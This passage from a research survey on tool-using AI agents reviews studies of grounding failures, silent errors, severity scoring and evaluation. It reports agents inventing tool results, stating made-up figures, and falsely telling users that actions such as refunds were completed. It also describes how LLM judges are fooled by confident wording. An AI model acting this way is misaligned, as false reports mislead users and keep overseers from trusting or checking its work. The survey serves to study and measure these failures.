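The highest rates were 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B and 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B had no flagged runs, and the other nine models ranged from 0.5% to 18%. These figures are lower bounds, because the program missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge found and rarely flagged a run that the judge did not. The judge flagged 65.5% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs.

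Much of the fabrication came from the test software. The models wrote their tool requests as lines of text, and nothing made them wait for the result after a request. If a model wrote a request and a final answer together, the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool ran. This happened in 462 of the proprietary models' 469 runs without a tool call. Suppose Tom's agent writes a request for the thermostat setting and, on the next line, "It is set to 21 °C." The answer doesn't rest on the record, but the agent did request it, and software that paused the agent after the request would have fetched it.

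The rates depend on the setup as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in the main test, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Using simulated tools seems to matter less. In a separate trial, four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks each with simulated and with real tools, and the share of fabricated runs was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. All 13 models in the main test are from earlier generations, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

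The study also shows that such answers easily pass a check that doesn't include the trace. A crude text comparison, which searched for words from a short description of the task, marked 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers correct in runs without altered arguments. When Gurram also checked the calls and the returned values, only 5.6% of the same runs passed. Three human annotators, who also had only the task descriptions to compare against, accepted eight answers in which the agent described a plausible result without running any tool.

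Gurram has since revised the paper and withdrawn several earlier claims, including a precision figure, based on only 40 runs, for the fabrication program. Numbers quoted from the first two versions may no longer be valid.

### Missing calls on checkable tasks

Omission is common even where an evaluator can check the result. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about environmental data for Spain and Portugal. One task asks whether Murcia or Córdoba is better suited to storing carbon dioxide underground. The expected solution is a single call to `compare_areas`, which returns 68.5% for Murcia and 68.4% for Córdoba, effectively a tie. Every model failed this task, and most runs never made the call.

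Of 1,429 failed runs, 68.0% lacked at least one expected tool call. Another 19.3% lacked a required term in the answer, and 9.7% contained a wrong value. The published accuracy figures imply that these failures came from about 2,400 runs of the 93 main tasks, so roughly two in five of all runs lacked an expected call.

The high count of missing calls overstates the number of skipped lookups. The scoring program records only the first check that a run fails, and it checks for missing tools first, so a run with both a missing call and a wrong number is counted only as a missing call. An agent may also have reached the data with a different tool. Looking up Murcia and Córdoba separately with `analyze_area` could support a good answer, but it would still count as a missing call to `compare_areas`. Some of the expected tools, such as the one that draws a chart, don't retrieve any evidence.

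Diaz-Ireland and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly by not calling the right tool, rather than by misreading correct results. The order of the checks favours that conclusion, though the gap between 68% and 9.7% is wide. Because the program looked for the calls directly, the figures don't show how many of the missing calls would have led to a visibly wrong answer.

### When the fact is already in the conversation

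If Tom asks for the thermostat setting and then asks whether it is below 18 °C, the agent can answer the second question from the earlier result, which is still in its context, without making another call. It can also rely on Tom's own statement that the humidifier is broken. Neither case is a grounding failure, but a program that checks for a call after every question would wrongly flag both.

It is different if Tom asks again the next morning, because he needs the current setting and last night's reading may no longer be right. An agent that repeats that reading without looking has committed a grounding failure, even if nobody has touched the thermostat. By contrast, the agent in the earlier case of the outdated record had looked.

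How long a result stays usable depends on what it describes. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations that end in a question about something the agent had looked up earlier. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and annotators judged whether the agent should look again. The annotators had a clear preference in only 3,016 of the 5,592 versions.

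The researchers scored each model on those 3,016 versions by averaging how often it called a tool when people wanted a call and how often it refrained when they didn't. Random choices would score 50%. None of the 18 models exceeded 65%, even when the text included the time of every message. Adding the times made most models call tools more often, even when a fresh lookup was unnecessary.

### When general knowledge is enough

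Advice to leave phones outside the bedroom doesn't depend on Ines and Tom's records, so giving it without a lookup isn't a grounding failure, however many tools the agent had. The same routine can also include advice that does depend on the records, such as running the humidifier, so an evaluator has to check whether each piece of advice depends on them.

Some researchers define whether a model needs a tool by what it can do without one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models attempt arithmetic problems and factual questions ten times each without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model unless all ten answers were right. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't use it in 39.0% of the arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B did so in only 3.5%, but called the calculator unnecessarily in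 38.2%.

That definition works well for calculators, since a problem may be easy for one model and too hard for another. It makes no difference for Tom's thermostat, because every model has to be given the setting. If a model skips the calculator and gets a multiplication wrong, the error isn't a grounding failure, because the product of two numbers isn't a fact about the user's environment. Unnecessary calls aren't grounding failures either, but *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that they can lower performance when the model already does well without the tool.

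### When the agent reads the right record but doesn't use it

If an agent reads about the humidifier fault and recommends the humidifier anyway, that is an "ignored result" grounding failure. Its trace contains the right call and the right result, so a check that only counts lookups would pass it.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found many such cases among agents that carry out actions. They examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks) and AppWorld (a simulation of everyday apps).

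| Failed runs | Agent had the information but acted against it | Agent never obtained the information | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| AppWorld | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The samples are small, and a script or a language model assigned the labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to overlook a fact if they read it many steps earlier or if it sits in a long, cluttered result. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports a similar problem in scientific investigations, where agents usually came across the deciding evidence but often failed to act on it.

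Leaving a fact out isn't always a failure. Suppose the agent reads that Ines has asthma and suggests only dimmer lights and quiet music. The routine doesn't mention asthma, but nothing in it conflicts with the condition. If the agent adds a lavender candle, it has ignored a fact that should have changed the advice.

This failure is hardest to judge when the advice fits the record by coincidence. The agent reads Ines's profile and recommends the air purifier, but it would have recommended a purifier to anyone. Strictly speaking, this is a grounding failure, like the post-rationalized citations that Wallat and colleagues found. A grader can't detect it from the answer or the list of tool calls.

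### When the agent consults only part of what matters

Suppose the agent recommends both the purifier and the humidifier but checks only the purifier. Only the advice about the purifier is grounded, so the routine contains a grounding failure.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, state a rule for actions that also suits recommendations. If *R*(*a*) is the set of facts that an action *a* requires, then

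*a* is supported if and only if every fact in *R*(*a*) is established before *a*.

The facts must concern the right object. Reading the amount of one charge doesn't support refunding another, even if the amounts match, and a working purifier is no evidence about the humidifier. Like an answer, an action can also be right by luck. A correct refund lacks support if the agent never checked that the customer was entitled to it.

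Lin and colleagues applied the rule to 656 simulated cases in six fields, including smart homes. They tested five models, each in two sets of agent software. When the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, the agents stopped before completing the required investigation in 22% to 63% of cases. When a case called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the runs that attempted one acted before collecting all the evidence. For Claude Opus 5, that figure was 39% or 43%, depending on the software, and for GPT-5.6 it was 46% or 50%. Once the evidence was complete, single actions succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten setups. Unlike the ALFWorld agents, these agents had more trouble collecting the evidence than acting on it.

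Studies also classify partial evidence differently. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) attributes a wrong answer to a retrieval gap if the agent found none of the key documents, and to a utilization gap if it found at least some. An agent that answers wrongly after finding only half of the evidence therefore counts as having used its evidence badly, whereas Lin and colleagues would call its investigation incomplete. Even with the retrieval gap defined this narrowly, it accounted for most errors in five of the six search agents.

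Newer models still have both problems. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark for investigating cyberattacks, GPT-6-Astra never obtained the available evidence for 20.0% of the attack steps it could have reported. For another 22.4%, it obtained enough evidence but didn't cite it in its report. A missing citation is a weaker sign of a grounding failure than a missing lookup, since the model may have used the evidence without citing it.

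For an open task, the set of required facts depends partly on what the agent recommends. If its routine doesn't use the humidifier, the agent doesn't need to check the humidifier's status. It always needs the residents' profiles, though, because it can't know that a scented candle is a bad idea until it has read about the asthma. An agent that reads both profiles and checks every appliance it recommends has read the data that matters for Tom's evening, even if it never opens the record for the kitchen oven.

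## Visible errors and serious errors

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe an inverse relationship in which less visible errors tend to be more serious. To test this, an evaluator has to measure separately how often agents fail, how likely someone is to notice each failure, and how much harm the failure does if someone acts on the output. Several studies from 2026 measured the first two, and some of their results point against the claim. Researchers have paid much less attention to harm.

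### Frequency, visibility and severity

A failure can be trivial or serious, whether it is easy or hard to notice. The table shows four mistakes an assistant might make in Ines and Tom's flat.

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | It recommends the broken humidifier, which doesn't turn on. | It switches off the heating on a freezing night, and the flat is soon cold. |
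| Hard to notice | It suggests music that Ines finds slightly dull. | It suggests a scented candle, and nobody connects Ines's asthma attack with it. |

Engineers who study dependable systems call a failure signalled if the system detects it and issues a warning, and unsignalled if it does not. They grade the consequences on a separate scale. The detector can also miss a failure or raise a false alarm. These engineers use "silent failure" to mean that the system stops producing any output. This report uses the term as work on AI agents usually does, to mean a failure that produces normal-looking output and no warning.

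Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers developed in the late 1950s for military equipment, also treats these properties separately. For each way a part can fail, the analyst rates the severity of the worst effect, the probability of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it. Some versions multiply the three ratings to get a single risk number. If a seal leaks in an aircraft's brakes, for example, a computer warns the crew that brake pressure is low, but the worst effect is catastrophic because the aircraft may drift sideways on landing and hit something. The analyst records both the warning and the worst effect, so a good warning system doesn't lower the severity rating.

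Errors on closed tasks are visible partly because the benchmark has an answer key, which users don't have. A benchmark with a stored answer of 17 °C will mark a reply of 21 °C wrong every time. Tom asked because he didn't know the answer, so unless he checks the thermostat, he will probably believe the wrong number.

### Two readings of the inverse relation

The claim's meaning depends on what "severity" includes. If it includes going unnoticed, the inverse relation between visibility and severity is partly true by definition. People can correct a failure they notice, so an unnoticed one tends to do more damage than an equally bad one that is noticed. This applies to closed tasks as well as open ones, since a wrong thermostat reading is worse if Tom believes it than if he corrects it.

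If severity means the harm caused by acting on an output, the inverse relation between visibility and severity is an empirical claim and could be false. Most bad recommendations might be harmless, such as a suggestion of dull music, while a wrong answer to a closed question about a medicine dose could be dangerous. Serious failures might even be easier to notice because their effects are larger. Tom would notice a bedroom at 5 °C much sooner than one that is a degree too cool.

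To test the second reading, researchers would need raters to judge the harm of each failure without knowing whether anyone had noticed it, and then compare those ratings with how often people noticed the failures. The smart-home study has no such ratings.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 closed tasks and 100 open ones. The figures are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. For now, assume that a failure does no harm if someone notices it, because that person ignores the output.

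| | Closed tasks | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 30 |
| Failures that someone notices | 38 | 3 |
| Failures that nobody notices | 2 | 27 |
| Harm per unnoticed failure | 1 | 4 |
| Total unnoticed harm | 2 | 108 |

An evaluator who counts only visible errors gets rates of 38% and 3%, and may conclude that the agent is much better at open tasks. But the unnoticed harm is 54 times as high on the open tasks. In general,

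unnoticed harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share that fail, *d* is the share of failures that someone notices, and *h* is the average harm of an unnoticed failure. The number of tasks is the same here, so the factor of 54 comes from the other three terms. Open tasks fail 0.75 times as often, their failures are 18 times as likely to go unnoticed (90% against 5%), and each unnoticed failure does 4 times the harm. Most of the gap comes from visibility.

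The ranking can change with the harm figures, as the first two columns below show.

| Harm per unnoticed closed failure | Harm per unnoticed open failure | Total, closed | Total, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 27 |

In the second row, all failures are equally severe, but the open tasks still cause 13.5 times as much unnoticed harm. An evaluator who called that total "severity" would find an inverse relation between visibility and severity that came entirely from visibility. The third row might describe closed questions about medicine doses and open requests for playlists. The closed tasks in that row cause more harm, even though people notice 95% of their failures.

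The assumption that noticed failures are harmless also affects the ranking. Someone who notices a failure still has to get the answer another way, and may already have acted on the bad output. If an unnoticed failure of either kind counts as 1 and a noticed one as 0.8, the totals are 32.4 for closed tasks and 29.4 for open ones. The figure of 38 noticed failures also depends on someone having the right answers. If users without an answer key noticed only 20 of the 40 failures on closed tasks, the second row would be 20 for closed tasks and 27 for open ones, a much smaller gap.

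### Why error counts flatter an agent that makes no calls

An agent that makes no tool calls can't make a faulty one, so error counts like those in the smart-home study make it look more reliable than it is. Dividing the errors by the number of calls doesn't help, because such an agent's error rate is then zero divided by zero. Soni's tool-skip rate avoids this by counting a missing call as a failure.

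Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, show how much the treatment of such runs can vary within one study. They examined how failed actions affect the rest of a run, and they handled runs without tool calls in three ways:

- They left these runs out when they compared runs with and without errors.
- They also measured the share of a run's text that consists of failed actions and error messages. A run without calls scores 0, the best possible result.
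- They rewarded models in training for the share of their calls that worked. A run without calls again scores 0, but here that is the worst possible result.

Each choice may suit its purpose, but readers who see only one of these figures could get very different impressions of an agent that makes no calls, depending on which figure they see.

Error counts can also flatter an agent that does make calls, because some tools report success when they have failed.

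### Services that report failure as success

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this problem in commercial data services. They searched one service for people by job level and company size. A search for `vp` returned 28,417 people, but a search for `vice_president` returned none, because the service didn't recognise that spelling. When they wrote the company size as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when they left the size out. The service reported success every time. An empty list might lead a careful agent to check its search, but a long list, with many people from companies of the wrong size, gives it little reason to.

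Li and colleagues then sent altered requests to services from 27 companies. The outcome depended on how the service had published the rule that the request broke. When the tool's machine-readable description stated the permitted values or format, all 111 requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence meant for human readers, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. These counts exclude requests that the service interpreted correctly despite the alteration.

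They also gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. In 94 runs, the agent got a misleading empty result. It tried a different search value in 11 of them and never got a useful result. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. After a search returned nothing, one model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Most answers did include some caution.

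These percentages apply to agents that had already run into the problem. Li and colleagues chose searches that were likely to cause it, and when they repeated the experiment with two more companies' services, 355 tool calls produced no misleading empty results. But one of those services had a subtler failure. Its description mentioned only "used" and "new" cars, so when the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars.

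The fix can be simple. For the search value that caused the most trouble, adding the permitted values to the tool's machine-readable description cut silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Visibility in this case depended on the service more than on the model or the kind of task. (Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services.)

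### How often agents notice a wrong result

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents notice faulty tool results. Six models, standard and reasoning versions from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel agency and a share-trading account. In most runs, the test software introduced one of four kinds of fault. Three of them (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument) produced an explicit error. The fourth returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. A language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

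| Result of the call | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, no fault | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |

The first row is the baseline, because agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong. If they would have done so at the same rate in the faulty runs regardless of the fault, then a wrong value prompted a reaction in about 44% of the cases where they would not have reported a problem anyway ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)), and an explicit error in about 88%.

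The three kinds of explicit error had almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of the result. Telling two of the models to check every result didn't help; they noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The measure misses agents that noticed a problem but didn't mention it. The judge agreed with a human coder in 86% of 92 sampled runs.

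A test that uses mostly explicit errors will therefore make agents look better at handling faults than they are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with simulated faults, about 90% of which were explicit errors such as timeouts and refused connections. Most models did nearly as well with the faults as without them. This is good evidence about how models handle timeouts, but little evidence about how they handle wrong values.

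Kraishan's results on damage don't fit the inverse relation. Kraishan measured damage by comparing each environment's final state with its state after a fault-free run by the same model. Even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that rate is the fair baseline.

| Fault | Agent treated it as a problem | Same final state as a run without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
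| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |

The missing tool was the only fault that clearly changed the final state, and agents usually noticed it. They noticed wrong values least, and those had little effect on the final state. But the final state doesn't include what the agent tells the user. If a faulty tool gives Tom's thermostat setting as 24 °C when it is 17 °C, and the agent repeats the error, the run still counts as undamaged.

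Agents also reached the expected final state about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). Within a given kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat better, but the link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models. A noticed failure can still do harm, because an agent that notices a missing tool still doesn't have the tool.

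### Partial data and outright refusals

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined the answer that the user receives, which Kraishan's measure of damage leaves out. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and made selected tool calls fail. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known truth and labelled it correct, an honest failure (the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result) or fabricated (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact). The table shows four of the nine kinds of fault.

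| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Partial data caused fewer failures than denied permission (60.5% against 93.4%) but more than twice as many fabricated answers. An evaluator would therefore start with permissions to reduce the number of failures, but with partial data to reduce unnoticed errors. If all fabricated answers are equally harmful, partial data does more harm than denied permission when an honest failure is less than about 41% as harmful as a fabricated answer.

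In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the revenue "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, but the answer was grounded in the data the agent received, even though it was incorrect. Their fabrication rates therefore count silent errors in general, not only grounding failures.

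A second experiment varied what the tool returned while keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. An instruction never to make up missing values lowered fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where agents may not have noticed the gap.

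The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents notice such gaps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But in Kraishan's tests, the share of faults noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower for reasoning versions than for standard versions from the same families. Both results may be right, because Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked, while Kraishan compared different models.

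Silent failures occur in closed tasks as well as open ones. All the tasks in this study were closed, with a known correct answer, so the grader could identify every wrong total. A shop owner who asked for the revenue would not have that answer and would see only a confidently stated number.

### Runs with visible errors do worse

Wang and colleagues found that, in every setting they tested, runs with at least one failed action succeeded less often than runs without one. This is evidence that visible errors are not a good sign, though the results so far might suggest otherwise because such errors show that an agent is at least trying to use its tools. The table shows their results for ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

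| Model | Success in runs with an error | Success in runs without an error | Share of failed runs that had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 80.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.9% | 60.2% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% | 41.5% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2% | 40.1% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.8% | 78.1% | 8% |

Visible errors are a warning sign, but for four of the five models, most failed runs had none. Hard tasks probably explain part of the link between errors and failure, since they cause more of both. Wang and colleagues also found that errors have a small direct effect on success. They paused runs by Qwen3-8B and added failed actions and error messages to the history, without changing the simulated home or the number of actions left. The success rate fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they added the same amount of neutral text.

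The comparison covers only runs with at least one tool call. This restriction makes little difference in ALFWorld, where the agent has to act to do anything, but a large one in the mathematics tasks, where running code is optional. There, GPT-5 succeeded in 61.5% of tool-using runs with an error and 90.9% of those without, or 85.3% of tool-using runs overall. Its success rate over all runs was only 65.5%, so the runs without tool calls must have succeeded less than 65.5% of the time and made up at least 23% of all runs.

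A simple error counter would have classed those runs as error-free. GPT-5's success rate without errors would then be about 66% instead of 90.9%, and the gap between runs with and without errors would shrink from 29 points to less than 5. For Qwen3-8B, the gap would shrink from 19 points to less than 3. "No errors" can therefore describe two very different groups of runs, though this doesn't show that skipping the tool caused the failures, because GPT-5 may have skipped it on the hardest problems.

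Wang and colleagues tested only tasks with a definite right answer or end state. On those tasks, failures increased with the number of visible errors, whereas a general inverse relation would predict a decrease. An inverse relation could still appear when such tasks are compared with open-ended ones, but the study didn't make that comparison.

### How researchers score severity

Rabanser and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure severity directly. They used a set of customer-service tasks and GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools. GPT-4o read the full trace of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. It also rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings into three weights:

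| Rating | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 5.5 | Low | 0.25 |
| Above 5.5, up to 8 | Medium | 0.5 |
| Above 8, up to 10 | High | 1 |

A task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those tasks).

The formula keeps frequency and severity apart, because the average weight covers only the tasks with a violation. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have a violation, with eight low in severity, one medium and one high. The average weight is 0.35 and the safety score is 0.965, compared with 0.9725 if the high-severity violation had been low. Deleting a customer database instead of committing a low-severity violation could therefore lower an agent's score by less than one point out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide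 rare disasters like this.

They found that most violations were of low to moderate severity and that the newest models committed fewer. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Anyone with the records can check the right amount, so harmful errors also occur in tasks that have a correct answer.

The method suits agents that act on accounts and files better than agents that give advice. The judge's instructions put "wrong output" in the low range, with minor and recoverable problems, and reserve the highest ratings for destructive actions and data loss. The lavender candle in Tom's evening routine is a wrong output, so these examples make a low rating more likely, although the judge is also told to consider the actual impact and could rate it higher. Treating recoverable errors as less severe also mixes severity with visibility, because people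 can only recover from an error that they notice. A study that used this scale to test the inverse relation would therefore be biased towards finding it.

A judge that reads only the trace also can't recognise harm that depends on facts the agent never looked up, such as Ines's asthma.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may be an unreliable judge of safety, and they leave validation by people to future work. Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that this is more likely to be a problem when there is no known answer to check against. Their two language models agreed 94% of the time when comparing answers with a known truth, but only 67% of the time when sorting runs into types of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or retrying in a loop. Rating the harm of a recommendation is more like sorting runs, because there is no stored value for how much harm a scented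 candle will do to Ines.

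## Why an open task can reward skipping the data

On Tom's evening routine, an agent that ignores the household's records could score higher than one that reads them. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An open task has many acceptable answers.
2. An agent can produce some of them from general knowledge.
3. The scorer can't see the facts that would rule an answer out.
4. Using tools adds ways to fail that the scorer can see.

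The argument depends only on how two ways of working would score. It holds even if the agent doesn't know how it will be scored and doesn't intend to cheat.

### The argument as a formula

Suppose a scorer gives 1 point to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. Let

- *q* be the chance that it accepts an answer written without data,
- *r* be the chance that retrieval works,
- *a* be the chance that it accepts an answer after retrieval works, and
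- *b* be the chance that it accepts an answer after retrieval fails.

An agent that skips the data can expect a score of *q*, and an agent that uses its tools can expect *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. Skipping therefore wins when

*q* > *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

The figures below are invented. Retrieval works 70% of the time in both cases.

| | Closed task: the thermostat | Open task: the evening routine |
|---|---|---|
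| *q* | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| *a* | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| *b* | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Score without tools | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Score with tools | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 | 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.745 |

Using tools raises the score on the thermostat question from 0.05 to 0.68 but lowers the score on the routine from 0.80 to 0.745, even though the scorer rates routines based on successful lookups highest.

If *a* is greater than *b*, the same condition becomes *r* < (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). For the routine, the right-hand side is 0.857, so tools help only if retrieval works more than about 86% of the time. For the thermostat, the right-hand side is 0, so tools help if retrieval ever works.

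### Many acceptable answers and no answer key

One objection is that an open task also has many unacceptable answers, and an evaluator could write rules against them, such as a rule against answers that rely on a broken appliance.

That is true, but the evaluator loses the easiest check, which is to compare the answer with a stored one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much this matters by varying what the same LLM judge is shown. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing would score 0.5.

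| What the judge saw besides the output | Questions with one correct answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A correct reference answer | 0.919 | 0.552 |

When only one answer was right, a correct answer was the most useful thing to show the judge. For summaries, where many versions are acceptable, showing a reference summary didn't help. When the judge also had the article, adding the reference lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged true sentences that the reference left out. The summary results come from one judge and one collection of news articles. A reference routine for Ines and Tom could cause the same problem if a judge marked down a good routine for dimming the lights at nine instead of ten.

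### How far general knowledge goes

If most generic routines conflict with the facts about a home, a competent scorer will reject them and *q* will be low. So the premise holds for only some open tasks, and the only way to find out which ones is to test an agent without the data.

Kumar and colleagues ran such a test on the questions with one correct answer. Without any supporting text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.6% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6%. With all the supporting text, they answered 92.6% and 94.8% correctly. So even on a closed task, a model can earn a fair share of the points from general knowledge if the questions are about public facts.

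*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents answering questions about images often scored nearly as well with their tools disabled, and occasionally better. Those agents still had the data, because they could see the image. The smart-home study had no test without data, so *q* is unknown for its tasks and the 0.80 in the example is an assumption.

### Facts that the scorer can't see

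An error can be impossible to detect from the answer alone. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't estimate the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noted that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

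Giving a judge the document helped it catch such errors far more than using a more capable model did. The researchers tested three models on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 0.565 to 0.587, although the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. With the document, it ranged from 0.775 to 0.795.

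Showing the judge the facts doesn't always solve the problem. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. The judge also needs a criterion that makes the score depend on the facts. *RubricArmor* (2026), a study of scoring rubrics written by language models, points out that if a rubric omits an essential requirement, an answer can violate it and still get full marks. The smart-home judge's instructions, for instance, had no criterion for whether a plan would run.

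### False claims of success

A judge can also overlook evidence it was given. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on simulated customer-service tasks. A program compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Among the failures, Advani looked for "false success", in which the agent's last message claims a completed action that never happened. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains none.

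| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The remaining failures were ambiguous. The paper's text gives 48% for retail. False success occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail runs and 0.4% of all telecom runs, so the gap between domains doesn't come from counting only failures. A program sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot", and a human check of 200 cases confirmed 91.5% of its labels.

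Advani's explanation is that only the agent can change the records in the airline and retail tasks, whereas the simulated customer in the telecom tasks can check things for themselves. If the agent says a phone is connected again, the customer can look at the phone. A user who can check lowers *q* in the formula.

Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since only one domain was of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The search phrases, many of which concern refunds and reservations, may instead have missed false claims about phones. Such claims would often have ended up in the ambiguous group, but that group was about as large in telecom (18%) as in the airline tasks (17%).

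Advani then asked five LLM judges to tell false successes from real ones. The judges read the recorded run, including the tool results in most versions of the test. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best combination of judge and instructions reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, with the expected actions, didn't raise that figure. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases, trained on labelled runs, reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

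The paper also reports that, when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. Precision, the share of flagged runs that really were false successes, was 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. Since

share of false successes in the test set = precision × share flagged ÷ share found,

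false successes must have made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier (0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.72) and 45% of those used to test the judge (0.58 × 0.10 ÷ 0.13). When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find just 22% of them. The AUROC figures don't depend on this mix, so they are the better comparison, and they still put the judges far behind.

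The judges seem to have relied on the agents' wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent's closing message claimed success than when it admitted failure.

### Confident and fluent answers

In real runs, the wording of an agent's report varies along with other things, such as what the agent did. To isolate the effect of wording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so confident wording alone misled them about a quarter of the time.

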